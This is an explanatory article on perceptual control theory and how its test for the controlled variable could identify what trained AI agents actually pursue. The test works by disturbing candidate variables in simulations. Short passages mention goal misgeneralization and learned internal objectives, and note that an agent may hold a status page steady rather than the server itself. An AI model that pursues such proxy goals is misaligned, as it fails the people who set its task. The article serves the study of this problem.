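# Applying the test for the controlled variable to trained AI agents

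## Feedback control and trained agents

Perceptual control theory is a theory of behavior that William Powers, an American medical physicist and control engineer, developed from the 1950s on. It treats people and animals as feedback systems that act to keep certain quantities near certain values. The theory led to an experimental procedure called the test for the controlled variable. An experimenter who suspects that a system is keeping some quantity steady disturbs that quantity and checks whether the system's actions cancel the disturbance. Powers meant the test for living things, but the procedure does not require a living subject, and trained AI agents are obvious candidates for it.

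A warehouse robot might learn by trial and error to carry parcels to a loading bay. On every trip, it would deliver the parcel, drain its battery, wear a track in the floor, and finish under the bright lamp over the bay. Watching more deliveries would not show which of these results the robot is pursuing and which are side effects, because they always occur together.

Marken's textbook on the theory's research methods, *The Study of Living Control Systems*, makes the same point by retelling a parable of William James's. Iron filings move to a magnet and Romeo moves to Juliet, and both look equally intent on arriving. An observer has to interfere to see the difference. The filings stop at a card placed between them and the magnet, but Romeo climbs a wall placed between him and Juliet.

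### The feedback loop

A thermostat that runs both a heater and an air conditioner has all the parts of a control system. The controlled variable is the room's temperature, which a sensor turns into an internal measure called the perceptual signal. The dial sets the reference value, the temperature at which the room should stay. The difference between the reference value and the perceptual signal is the error, which drives the output, either heating or cooling. The output changes the temperature, and with it the perceptual signal and the error, so the system forms a closed loop. Sunshine, an open window or a roomful of guests is a disturbance, because it also changes the temperature.

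The loop's feedback must also be negative, which means that an error produces output that shrinks the error. Marken counts a closed loop as a control system only in that case. If an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that it turns on the heat when the room is too warm, the same parts drive the temperature away from the dial setting.

How well the loop works depends mostly on its loop gain, the factor by which an error grows on one trip around. Write *q* for the controlled variable, *r* for the reference value, *d* for what the disturbance adds to *q*, and *G* for the loop gain. If the sensor is accurate and the output is proportional to the error, two equations hold at the same time:

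q = output + d

output = G(r − q)

Putting the second into the first gives q = G·r − G·q + d. Collecting the terms in *q* on one side gives q(1 + G) = G·r + d, and therefore

**q = (G·r + d) / (1 + G)**

For example, suppose the afternoon sun alone would warm the room by 10 degrees, and we measure temperature relative to the dial setting, so that r = 0.

| Loop gain G | Degrees above the setting | Contribution of the output |
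|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 |
| 30 | about 0.3 | about −9.7 |
| 100 | about 0.1 | about −9.9 |

As the gain rises, the controlled quantity *q* approaches the reference value *r*, and the output approaches the exact opposite of the disturbance. The controlled quantity therefore shows almost no trace of the disturbance, while the output, which the system does not hold steady, varies with it. *Living Control Systems*, a 1989 collection of Powers's papers, illustrates this with a motor-driven gun barrel. Someone who pushes down on the barrel would think it was set in concrete, but it would drop to the deck if the power were cut.

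He also gives the example of a soldier who stands at attention with one arm straight down while an experimenter pulls the arm sideways with a force of one kilogram. If only gravity resisted the pull, the arm would swing out to about 30 degrees, but it moves only 1 degree. Under the formula, a disturbance keeps 1/(1 + G) of its natural effect, where G is the gain, so a thirtieth of the effect corresponds to a gain of 29.

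A control loop with a gain of 30 can be stable. Powers recalls a well-known cyberneticist announcing that any gain above one would make the error explode, because each trip around the loop would multiply it. That reasoning treats the loop as a string of separate events, but input and output change together. H. S. Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, found in the late 1920s how to keep a high-gain loop stable, which requires a slower response somewhere in the loop. So the formula describes where the loop settles, but not how it gets there. A gust that comes and goes before the heater can react will move the temperature by nearly its full natural amount. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015), a paper on the statistics of control loops, accordingly requires that a test disturbance be of a size and speed that the system can handle.

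### Control of input

The equations above assumed an accurate sensor. If we leave out the sun but put a lamp next to the thermostat, so that the sensor reads 3 degrees too high, the perceptual signal is q + 3. The air conditioner responds to that signal, so at a gain of 30 it holds the sensor reading 0.1 degrees above the setting while the room ends up 2.9 degrees too cold.

Powers built his theory on this property. The central claim of his book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) is that organisms control their inputs rather than their outputs. He rejected the view in psychology that behavior is a response to a stimulus. In his account, organisms vary their actions as circumstances change to keep certain perceptions the same. For example, a driver on a windy road keeps adjusting the steering wheel so that the car appears to stay in the same place in the lane.

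One control system can also set the reference value for another. When the soldier is told to point at a passing helicopter, the arm still resists a quick shove, but over several seconds it moves to follow the helicopter. Powers explains this with a second loop, which controls the angle between the arm and the line of sight to the helicopter by setting the reference value for the arm's position. The arm's position is thus a controlled variable over half a second, but over ten seconds it is only a means of controlling the angle. An experimenter who tests on only one of these time scales will miss one of the two controlled variables. Powers added higher levels to this hierarchy, from sequences of action up to principles and whole conceptions of oneself.

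Researchers disagree about where a control diagram should show the reference value, and their disagreement bears directly on AI. Engineers who study pilots and gunners usually place it in the environment, as the target that the task prescribes. Marken, following Powers, places it inside the person. The two diagrams have the same mathematics, but using the first means assuming that the person is trying to do what the task prescribes, and it is doubtful whether that assumption holds for a trained agent.

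The theory has remained a minority view. *Behavior*, a 2015 review of Powers's book of the same name, finds the lower levels of the hierarchy well supported and the higher ones speculative. It also gives the impression that some psychologists adopted the theory but that it never became dominant. *Perceptual Control Theory*, a topic page on the discussion site LessWrong, collects harsher complaints that some experimental successes may owe more to fitting parameters than to the theory, and that the theory has no proper account of how a system stores information. These objections matter for explaining the human mind, but much less for the test, which needs only a system whose actions feed back on its inputs. One can disturb a variable and see whether it moves without accepting any of the hierarchy.

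### Agents that learn

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns from a numerical score called the reward. At each step it receives an observation, such as camera images or joint angles, and a neural network turns the observation into an action. The rule the network computes is the agent's policy. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. After training, engineers usually freeze the parameters and use the policy as it is.

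A language-model agent starts from a network that has learned to predict text. Developers train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks, then surround it with software that carries out the commands it writes, such as running a program or opening a page, and adds the results to its next input. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) formalizes such an agent as a control system with five parts: the states of the world, the observations, an internal memory, the available tools and a policy. At each step, the agent receives only a partial observation of the world. Like the thermostat beside the lamp, it can respond only to what it senses, which may differ from the actual state of the world. For example, a coding agent receives a report that a program passed its checks, and if the agent is holding something steady, it has to rely on such reports to do so.

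Both kinds of agent act in a closed loop, because their actions change what they observe next. A network that labels photographs has no such loop, because its label for one picture does not affect the next picture, so the test does not apply to it. A closed loop does not guarantee control, however. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts brains, which evolution shaped for feedback control from the start, with language-model agents, which begin as text predictors that engineers later adapt for control. Whether such an agent holds anything steady, and how tightly, has to be measured case by case. A network with memory may also anticipate a disturbance or try a new plan when the old one fails. The simple formula then gives at best an effective gain, which summarizes how much of a disturbance remains.

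While a network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Its parameters stay fixed after training, but its activations change with each input, and researchers can read and overwrite them while the network runs. An experimenter can therefore disturb the agent's surroundings, as with a person or an animal, and can also intervene inside the network. Few experiments on living subjects can intervene internally with any precision. Powers remarked that the voltages in an electronic control system are all alike until an engineer names them and gives them a function, and no engineer has done this for the activations of a trained network. If the network contains a reference value at all, it may be a recognizable pattern of activations, or it may be spread across the parameters with no separate signal to find.

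The test is needed even though the developers chose the reward, because the reward acts on the network only during training, by selecting among policies according to what they do in the training situations. Once the parameters are frozen, the policy can run without a reward signal. In the warehouse, a policy that heads for the loading bay and a policy that heads for the brightest lamp earn the same reward as long as the lamp hangs over the bay. Which one training produces depends on other things, such as which is easier for the network to compute. Experiments on goal misgeneralization have produced agents that skillfully pursue the wrong one of two results that coincided in training.

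*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) popularized a more elaborate version of this worry, in which a network may learn to search internally for actions that score well on an objective of its own. One of the paper's examples is TreeQN, an agent whose designers built planning into it. The paper suggests that a sufficiently expressive network without that design could learn a similar algorithm. The warehouse case doesn't depend on internal search, because even a simple policy can behave in ways that its reward doesn't favor.

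For language-model agents, the written instruction is another candidate for the reference value. Like the setting on a thermostat's dial, it counts as a reference value only if the system responds to it. An agent instructed to "keep the server running" may be controlling the server's uptime, the content of the status page, or nothing.

### The state of the evidence

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the test for the controlled variable, under that name, on a trained neural network. *Ensoul* (Roachford, 2023), a proposal for evolving low-power intelligent systems, states that the protocol for finding a controlled variable is the same for natural and artificial systems, but leaves experiments to later papers.

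Researchers in the theory's community have mostly approached AI in other ways. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games Using the Same Perceptual Control Architecture Without Training* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2021) describes a game player built from hand-designed feedback loops. It played well without training, so it demonstrates the theory as engineering but doesn't help us find out what a trained player controls. The annual conference abstracts from the theory's international association (IAPCT, 2025) include a panel comparing the theory with machine learning. The association's overview of the following year's meeting (IAPCT, 2026) presents AI chiefly as a tool for thinking through and modeling the theory.

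Machine-learning researchers also disturb trained agents, but not to identify controlled variables. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) took 21 trained controllers of a simulated running animal, froze their policies and introduced perturbations partway through a run. Both the intervention and the system suit the test, but the paper measures how well states and actions predict one another. It does not compare how much a suspected variable moved with how much it would have moved without control. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), language-model agents had to keep the average temperature of two heaters at a setpoint while a fan cooled one of them. The experimenters had assigned the controlled variable, so there was no unknown variable to identify.

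*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes, but does not run, a protocol that shuffles the order of an agent's retrieved documents and adds noise of 1, 5 or 10 percent to the numbers its tools return. Under this protocol, disproportionate instability in the agent's output would indicate a closed loop, whereas Powers's test looks for a variable that is more stable than expected. The two are compatible, since a loop can hold one quantity steady by letting another vary, but an experimenter who records only the varying quantity will miss the one being held steady.

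*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, states that no established methodology exists for reliably attributing goals to agents. It combines behavioral tests in a grid world with analysis of the model's internal representations. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use feedback loops and disturbances, as the test does, but they treat humanity as the controller and ask how people can keep setting and achieving their own goals as AI spreads. They offer a conceptual framework, with no experiment on an agent. The evidence on trained agents therefore has to come from experiments that contain parts of the test, such as a disturbance, a measured recovery or, in some cases, a direct change to the activations.

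## The test for the controlled variable, step by step

Disturbing a variable and seeing that it stays put is only part of the test. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, a series of articles for the computer magazine BYTE, listed nine steps, and several of them serve to catch an experimenter who has mistaken something else for control. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, adds that an experimenter whose candidate fails should go back and try another. Put together, the procedure has seven steps:

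1. Choose a candidate variable, a quantity that can change and that the system's actions could affect.
2. Predict how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Apply disturbances of different sizes and in different directions.
4. Compare the actual effect with the prediction. If they match, drop the candidate.
5. If much of the effect is missing, find out what canceled it and whether that was the system's own action.
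6. Find out how the system senses the variable, and block that sense. The variable should now move as predicted.
7. Revise the candidate and repeat, until no rival accounts for the results equally well.

### What each step rules out

A quantity that the system cannot affect may hold still for reasons of its own. Powers gives an example with three cursors that drift left and right on a screen while a person moves a single handle. The handle's position H adds to the drift D of cursors 1 and 3 and subtracts from the drift of cursor 2. With a little practice, a person can hold any one cursor still, or keep cursor 1 level with cursor 2. But nobody can control the gap between cursors 1 and 3, because the handle shifts both by the same amount:

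**C1 − C3 = (D1 + H) − (D3 + H) = D1 − D3**

The prediction keeps the experimenter from mistaking a heavy or well-supported object for a control system. For example, if someone leans on a parked truck and it doesn't move, that isn't evidence of control. Powers imagines pushing a life-size statue that ought to tilt. If it stays upright, the experimenter may find an iron rod bracing it from behind, in which case the prediction was wrong because it left out the rod.

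The position of a ball in a bowl is easier to mistake for a controlled variable, because the ball returns to its old place after a push. Suppose the bottom of the bowl curves with a radius of 10 centimeters. A steady sideways push equal to a tenth of the ball's weight moves the ball about 1 centimeter (10 × 0.1), where gravity balances the push. On a flat table, the same push would roll the ball off the edge. An experimenter who based the prediction on a flat table would see almost none of the expected movement and might conclude that the position was controlled. One who accounted for the bowl would predict 1 centimeter, observe 1 centimeter and drop the position as a candidate.

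Under a steady push, a ball in a bowl and a variable in a control loop can move by the same amount, because a more sharply curved bowl reduces the displacement just as a higher loop gain does. The size of the displacement therefore can't show by itself whether the variable is controlled. Gravity acts directly on the displaced ball, while a control system has to sense the displacement and use energy to oppose it. An experimenter can therefore disable the control system by blocking its sensor or cutting its power, but a bowl has no sensor or power supply to disable.

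Sometimes the experimenter can measure the unopposed effect instead of calculating it. Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, describes a game in which two people each hook a finger into one end of a pair of knotted rubber bands. One person, the controller, tries to keep the knot over a dot on the table while the other, the experimenter, disturbs it by moving their end. If a wooden peg fixes the controller's end, the knot moves half as far as the experimenter's finger. When the controller holds that end instead, the same pull hardly moves the knot.

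Varying the disturbance makes coincidence a less likely explanation. Marken's example is a fugitive who sees the same car in the mirror for miles. The driver may be following the fugitive or taking the same route. If the fugitive makes a series of random turns and the car is still there, coincidence is very unlikely.

Runkel says that if a disturbance has its full predicted effect, the variable is certainly not controlled. That is a little too strong, because the disturbance may have been too fast or too large for the system to counter. Runkel himself tells the experimenter in the rubber-band game to move slowly.

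Tracing the missing effect to its cause helps the experimenter avoid attributing control to the wrong system. A thermostat may keep a room at 20 degrees all evening while someone reads there, but the reader isn't controlling the temperature. Marken (2001), in *More Mind Readings*, therefore counts a missing effect as control only if the organism's own actions cause it. In Powers's statue example, the experimenter notices that the base tilts to counter each push, and follows the wires from its motors to a black box. Later, when the experimenter disables this system and the statue tilts, an angry groundskeeper leaps out of the bushes. The groundskeeper may be a second control system for the same variable.

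Blocking the system's sensing of the candidate variable shows whether the system responds to that variable or the variable stays steady only as a side effect. The statue's experimenter first covers a nearby photocell. The floodlights come on, but the statue still resists a push, so the photocell was part of the lighting system. The right sensors are four strain gauges in the base. When the experimenter disconnects them, a push tilts the statue. The gauges measure where the load presses on the base, not the statue's angle. If someone hung a weight on one of its arms, the system would presumably tilt the upright statue to re-center the load.

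The same precaution works with people. In an experiment that Marken first published in 1983, a joystick moved both a square and a diamond, and separate disturbances acted on each. The subject meant to move only one, and switched to the other whenever a tone sounded. Marken could follow the switches by comparing how much the square moved with how much it would have moved without control. When a subject moved the joystick without looking at the screen, the regular switching disappeared from the record, so moving the joystick was not enough to produce the signs of control.

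Another experiment by Marken, from 1982, shows why a candidate variable should be compared with alternatives. Runkel reports it in a different book, *Casting Nets and Testing Specimens*. Two subjects pressed keys that moved two lines on a screen, again with a separate disturbance on each line, and wrote down beforehand which line they intended to move. If a subject had pressed nothing, each line would have followed its disturbance exactly, with a correlation of 1. The correlation averaged −.05 for one subject and .09 for the other on the intended line, and .36 and .34 on the unintended line. The intended line had the lower correlation on all 20 trials, although once by only .03.

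The unintended line's correlation was far below 1 even though nobody was controlling it, because key presses meant for the other line gave it extra movement unrelated to its own disturbance. An experimenter who tested only the unintended line might have reported weak control.

### The coin game

Powers's coin game lets two people practice choosing and revising candidates. One of them, the controller, lays out four coins in a pattern and writes down what the pattern is. The other, the experimenter, has to discover it by moving coins. If a move spoils the pattern, the controller moves a coin to restore it, and otherwise says "no error." In Runkel's account, which follows Powers's closely, the experimenter can stop once sure they can make three moves that the controller will correct and three that the controller will leave alone.

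Suppose the controller sets out a dime, a nickel, a penny and a quarter in a neat, evenly spaced row, and has written down "alphabetical order, left to right." A game might go like this:

| Experimenter's move | Controller's reply | Candidate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the nickel up, out of the row | "No error" | A straight line |
| Slides the quarter farther right | "No error" | Even spacing |
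| Moves the quarter to the left end | Moves it back to the right | Any pattern in which the coins are interchangeable |
| Swaps the nickel and the penny | Swaps them back | The largest coin on the right |

The experimenter probably began with the straight line because it was the most striking thing about the layout, but the controller wasn't trying to maintain it. The coins were in a row only because the controller had set them down tidily.

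After these four moves, two candidates remain. The controller may be keeping the coins in alphabetical order, or only keeping these four coins in this order. Rearranging the four coins cannot distinguish these candidates, because both allow the same layouts, but adding a fifth coin could. If the experimenter puts a half-dollar at the right end, a controller who is keeping alphabetical order should move it between the dime and the nickel, while one who is keeping only the original four in order should leave it there.

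The stopping rule needs both kinds of move because a guess can be too strict or too loose. The guess "a straight row in alphabetical order" is too strict, so an experimenter who holds it will expect corrections that never come. "The quarter on the right" is too loose, so a correction after swapping the nickel and the penny will surprise the experimenter.

Even players who satisfy the rule may disagree about what the pattern is. In one of Runkel's examples, the experimenter calls it a Z, the controller calls it an N and an onlooker sees a zigzag, yet all three can predict the same corrections. The test identifies which layouts the controller will defend, but not the words the controller uses to think of them.

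The game leaves out the harder parts of the procedure. A coin stays where the experimenter pushes it unless someone moves it, so the prediction is trivial, and anyone can see whose hand moves it back. The controller doesn't have to speak, though. Runkel points out that silence can stand for "no error," so the same method will work with any creature.

### How observers misread intentions

*Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) measured how well people can identify a controlled variable when they can only watch, unlike players of the coin game, who can move the coins. The study used a 32-second video of the rubber-band game, played on a whiteboard with pens in the ends of the bands so that both players left a trace. The demonstrator moved his pen about, and the volunteer was told to keep the knot over a dot. Viewers watched the video and wrote down what they thought the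 volunteer's instructions were.

| Study | Viewers new to the video | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, university open days | about 100 | 0 |
| 2, online | 203 | 26 |
| 3, university open day | 79 | 9 |

Many viewers thought the volunteer had to copy the demonstrator, mirror him or draw something, such as a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. In the third study, Willett and colleagues told 40 viewers to watch the knot closely and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five people in the first group and four in the second found the right answer, so directing their attention made no detectable difference. But the instruction may have only weakly affected where people looked, since the knot group rated the time they spent looking at the knot at only 4.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10.

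To check that the volunteer was doing what he had been told, the team built a control model that received only the position of the knot. The model's pen movements accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the volunteer's. It drew the same kangaroos without a reference value for a drawing, and it mirrored the demonstrator's pen without receiving that pen's position. The fit improved when the model held the knot slightly to one side of the dot. The researchers attribute this to the volunteer's angle of view, from which an off-center knot looked centered, so he was controlling the alignment as he saw it.

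One video cannot show how often people misread intentions in general, especially since viewers in a pilot study had already misread this demonstration. But Marken found a similar weakness with a different task. He used a mouse that moved three figures on a screen at once, each with its own disturbance, and steered one of them intentionally. Six observers tried to identify that figure in 20 trials each. Four did no better than chance (one in three), and the other two were right about 65 percent of the time. A computer program could identify the figure by checking which path was least related to its own disturbance, but unlike the observers, it knew what the disturbances were.

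### When a plain disturbance is not enough

Some candidates are hard to separate because almost anything that changes one also changes the other. Marken's 2014 tracking experiment is an example. A target moved up and down a screen, and the participant used a mouse to keep a cursor, which was some distance to the side, level with it. The obvious candidate is the vertical distance between cursor and target, but another is the angle between the horizontal and a line joining the two. Both are zero when the cursor is level with the target, and the target's movements disturb both, so good tracking is consistent with control of either.

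The horizontal separation can be used to tell the candidates apart because it affects only the angle. When the target is 10 pixels above the cursor, the angle is about 2.9 degrees at a separation of 200 pixels, but only 0.7 degrees at 800. In the plain test, however, the experimenter looks for a missing effect, which requires a disturbance that the participant can cancel. The mouse moved the cursor only up and down, so the participant could do nothing about the separation. Marken therefore had to use simulations to work out how the separation would affect tracking under each candidate.

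He wrote one control model that controlled distance and another that controlled angle, and adjusted the gain and the speed of response in each to fit the human data. If *x* is the vertical distance and *s* the separation, the angle is arctan(x/s), and a small change in *x* changes it at the rate

**s / (s² + x²), which is close to 1/s when x is much smaller than s.**

Doubling the separation therefore halves the signal that a given misalignment produces, which also lowers the loop gain. A person who controls the angle should track less accurately as the separation grows, but the separation should not affect accuracy if the person controls the distance.

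Two participants each completed ten one-minute trials, at five separations with an easy and a difficult target movement. Both tracked less accurately at wider separations. The squared correlation between human and model performance, R², averaged .51 for the distance model and .99 for the angle model. The .99 somewhat overstates the angle model's fit, because R² measures only whether human and model performance rise and fall together. The angle model tracked much better than the people did at every separation, until Marken added random noise of 3 percent to its output.

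Marken also tested a version of the distance model that assumes people cannot see a vertical distance below some threshold, which rises with the separation. With four thresholds chosen to fit, this version matched overall performance about as well as the angle model with noise, but it did worse on the moment-to-moment path of the cursor. The model's cursor stayed a fixed distance from the target, while the participants' cursors wandered around it. This version also needed four extra numbers, while the angle model needed one. These results are good evidence that the two participants controlled angle rather than distance on this one task, but a variable that neither model included might fit better still.

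### Honey bees in the wind

Animals cannot take instructions, so an experimenter has to find a variable they already control or train them to control one. In *Living Control Systems: Exploring a Teleonomic Account of Behavior in Apis mellifera*, Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025) trained 14 honey bees to land on an orange dot and drink sugar water. The candidate variable was the distance between bee and food, with a reference value of zero, and the disturbance was wind from a small fan.

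Each bee had three trials with the fan off and nine with it on, blowing at 3.6 meters per second from the front, the left or the right of the landing site. Thirteen bees landed on every trial. They varied their approaches, were sometimes blown back and pushed forward again, and eventually favored a path straight into the wind. The remaining bee landed on all three trials with the fan off but on none with it on.

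This covers the middle of the procedure. The experimenters varied the direction of the disturbance, and the videos show the bees overcoming it by their own flying. But they didn't estimate where the wind would have carried a bee that made no correction, and they recorded only whether a bee landed, which is little evidence of how tightly it controls its distance. They also didn't block a sense or test a rival candidate. A bee that was keeping the orange dot in the center of its view, or following the smell of sugar, would also have reached the food. Moving the dot away from the sugar water, or covering one of the bee's senses, would have begun to separate these possibilities.

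### The steps for a trained network

We have no published example of applying the procedure to a trained network, so we have to work out how it applies from the steps. We will use the warehouse robot as an example and assume that it runs in a simulator with its parameters frozen.

For each candidate variable, the experimenter writes a function that computes a number from the simulator's state, such as the robot's distance from the bay, its distance from the lamp or its battery charge. The experimenter then checks that the robot's actions can change the number and that its observations carry information about it. If the observations carry no information about the battery charge, even indirectly, the robot cannot be controlling it.

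For the prediction, the experimenter can save the simulator's state partway through a delivery and run it forward three times with the same random numbers:

- **Undisturbed:** the policy runs as usual, and the experimenter records its actions.
- **Disturbed, open loop:** the simulator shifts the robot 1 meter to the left and then replays the recorded actions.
- **Disturbed, closed loop:** the simulator shifts the robot by the same amount, but the policy chooses its actions from what it now observes.

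Suppose the robot finishes 1 meter from the bay in the open-loop run and 5 centimeters from it in the closed-loop run. Then 95 centimeters of the predicted effect are missing. The two runs differ only in how the policy responds, so its response must be the cause, and the comparison also completes the tracing step. Grooves in the floor that guide the wheels, or a separate safety system that steers stray robots back into their lanes, would act in both runs and so couldn't explain the difference.

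Replaying the recorded actions is a better baseline than switching the policy off. With the policy off, the robot ends up far from the bay whether or not anything shifts it, so by comparison any policy that drove blindly forward would appear to control its distance from the bay. But if the disturbance turns the robot by 90 degrees, the replayed actions drive it into a wall, which makes the predicted effect too large. Small disturbances reduce this problem.

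The experimenter can block a sense by masking part of the camera image or freezing a reading. But a network that has never received a blank image may behave erratically just because the image is unfamiliar, so its loss of control would be little evidence of what it was using the image for. It is safer to substitute a plausible but false reading, such as one recorded during another delivery, and check whether the robot corrects for an error that doesn't exist. The experimenter can alter an irrelevant input by a similar amount for comparison. A network with memory may also carry on correctly for some time without the input, so the block has to last longer than that.

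Moving the robot cannot show whether it controls its distance from the bay or from the lamp, because the two are in the same place. The experimenter has to move the lamp away from the bay. If the robot still goes to the bay, it is not controlling its distance from the lamp, but it may be heading for the bay itself, the yellow paint on the bay's edge, or a certain spot on its internal map.

The same steps apply to a language-model agent told to keep a server running. The experimenter stops the server and sees whether it comes back. If it does, a supervisor program may have restarted it without the agent, so the experimenter stops the server again with the agent's commands blocked. To find out whether the agent controls the server itself or the status page, the experimenter can stop the server while the page still shows it as running, then make the page show a failure while the server is fine.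 This comparison is informative only if the agent can also inspect the server directly, because an agent that can check only the page will be wrong in both cases, even if it is doing its best to keep the server up.

### What becomes easier and what becomes harder

A person remembers the last trial, and may get bored, improve or decide to do something else. Runkel warns that an experimenter whose subject changes a reference value has to start again. A frozen network can start from the same saved state any number of times without learning from earlier runs. The experimenter can also repeat a run exactly, once with the agent's corrections and once without, which is impossible with a bee in a gust of wind. But a policy with no randomness will do the same thing each time from the same state, so the experimenter has to vary the starting points and the disturbances, because identical runs add no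 information.

Access to the network's activations is another advantage, even though nobody has labeled them. Both advantages depend on the setting. A researcher who reaches a language model only through a company's online service usually cannot see or change its activations. Researchers also cannot restore the earlier situation after an agent has sent emails or bought things on live websites.

Unfamiliar states are a greater problem when testing trained agents than when testing people. People have been jostled all their lives, but a delivery robot trained only on smooth deliveries may spin in circles after a small shove. The shove would then have its full effect, and the experimenter following the procedure would drop the candidate variable, even though the robot may control it well in situations like those in training. The experimenter can start with disturbances no larger than the variation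 in training and increase them gradually. The result is a range within which the robot controls the variable, rather than a single yes or no.

Choosing the candidate variables is probably the hardest part. The players of the coin game share the ideas of a line, an order and an alphabet, and still guess wrong. In the tracking task, another variable did better on the test than the one that seemed obvious. A network may control some mixture of brightness, texture and position that has no name. Every named candidate would then pass only in part, to the extent that it varies with that mixture.

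With language-model agents, the likely candidates for the controlled variable may have no units of measurement. Marken concedes that quantities such as the honesty of a communication cannot be written as simple functions of physical variables. He suggests disturbing them anyway, for example by calling a speaker a liar, and using ratings to judge whether they have changed. An experimenter testing whether an agent controls the honesty of its reports therefore needs a reliable rating method before treating an unchanged rating as evidence of control.

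## Measuring how strongly a variable is controlled

A thermostat that lets a room drift by half a degree and one that lets it drift by five degrees can both pass the test, since both cancel part of every disturbance. The usual measure for comparing them is the stability factor, which is the variance expected without control divided by the variance observed. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) A factor of 1 means the variable varied as much as expected without control. A factor of 100 means its variance was a hundredth of that, so it typically strayed about a tenth as far from its mean.

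### Two meanings of expected variance

Powers defined the factor in a 1978 paper, *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*. In one of its experiments, four cursors moved up and down on a screen, each with its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four, the odd-numbered ones in one direction and the even-numbered ones in the other. The subject picked one cursor and held it still. Powers's formula was

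**S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)**

On this scale, 0 means no control, and control gives negative numbers. S was typically between −4 and −9 for the controlled cursor. Marken later dropped the square root and the subtraction and used the plain ratio, which makes Powers's range 25 to 100. A third version, 1 minus observed over expected variance, runs from 0 for no control to 1 for perfect control. A stability of 0.9 therefore means respectable control on the third scale but no control on Marken's.

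Those are differences of scale, but the sources also disagree about how to define the expected variation. Powers added the variance contributed by the handle to the variance contributed by the disturbance, as though the two were unrelated, and Marken did the same in 1983. But Marken's *Nature of Control* (2014), an online tracking demonstration, defines the expected variation as what would have happened if the person had done nothing, which leaves only the variation from the disturbance.

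The simple loop from the first section shows how much this matters. Let the reference value be constant at 0 and let the disturbance have variance V. Then

q = d / (1 + G)

output = −G·d / (1 + G)

The observed variance is V/(1 + G)², and the output's variance is G²V/(1 + G)². Dividing each version of the expected variance by the observed variance gives

**disturbance only: (1 + G)²**

**disturbance plus output: G² + (1 + G)²**

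| Loop gain G | Disturbance only | Disturbance plus output | Powers's S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | −1.2 |
| 10 | 121 | 221 | −13.9 |

At high gain, the second version is nearly double the first because the output varies almost as much as the disturbance. A published factor of 200 could therefore mean a gain of about 13 under the first version or about 9.5 under the second.

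The two versions disagree more seriously about variables that the system affects without controlling them. Suppose the subject holds cursor 1 still by moving the handle to cancel the disturbance on that cursor. Cursor 3 is moved by both its own disturbance and these unrelated handle movements, so if each disturbance has variance V, cursor 3 has variance 2V. Powers's version correctly gives cursor 3 a factor of 1, but the do-nothing version gives it ½, as if the subject were working to unsettle it. Powers's version is therefore better for finding out which of several variables a system is controlling, while the do-nothing version is better for measuring how much steadier the system makes a variable.

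Neither version gives the loop gain directly. The formula converts an S of −4 to a gain of 3, and an S of −9 to a gain of about 6.5. But when Powers fitted a simulation to his subjects' tracking, he estimated a gain of at least 30 for most practiced people, which would put S near −42. The estimates probably differ because the formula describes a loop that has settled, while these disturbances kept changing. A person follows them a little late and adds some tremor, and both increase the observed variance. The gain calculated from a stability factor is therefore an effective gain for one particular disturbance.

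### The "Mind Reading" experiment

Marken's 1983 paper, *"Mind Reading": A Look at Changing Intentions*, used the factor to track a person's changing intentions. In this experiment, one joystick moved both the square and the diamond, and the subject switched from one to the other at a tone. During each ten-minute run, a computer used a moving window of 240 samples to add the variances of the joystick and of the square's disturbance, then divide the sum by the variance of the square's position. Marken took a factor above 1.2 as a sign that the subject was moving the square on purpose.

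These were the factors just before each tone. In the control run, a subject moved the joystick without looking at the screen.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject IW | 1.43 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Subject RM | 1.86 | 1.14 | 2.01 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 0.73 | 1.62 |
| Control run | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.26 |

The high values are tiny beside Powers's 25 to 100, but that doesn't mean the subjects controlled the square badly. They weren't holding it still. Marken had asked them to move it back and forth however they liked, so the reference value was itself moving. Call the variance of the intended movement M, and suppose that control is perfect. The square's observed variance is then M. The joystick has to produce the intended movement and also cancel the disturbance, so its variance is M + V. Adding the disturbance's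 own V gives an expected variance of M + 2V, and the factor is

**(M + 2V) / M = 1 + 2V/M**

If the intended movement varies as much as the disturbance, perfect control gives a factor of only 3. If it varies ten times as much, the factor is 1.2, which is Marken's threshold. The do-nothing version would be even worse in this experiment because it gives V/M, or 0.1 in the second case.

The threshold is harder to defend. Marken took it from the F-distribution, which describes the ratio of two variances calculated from separate sets of independent measurements, and he put the chance of an uncontrolled square exceeding 1.2 at 5 percent. But his expected and observed variances come from the same samples, and those samples aren't independent of each other, because the disturbance changed slowly and a hand can't jump from one position to another.

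The threshold is easier to judge as a correlation. When the joystick and the disturbance vary equally, the factor equals 1/(1 + r), where *r* is the correlation between them. A factor of 1.2 then corresponds to a correlation of only −0.17. With about 100 independent samples, a correlation that negative occurs by chance one time in twenty. If Marken's 240 samples were worth only 24 independent ones, the threshold should have been about 1.5. All four of RM's high values would still pass, and none of IW's would.

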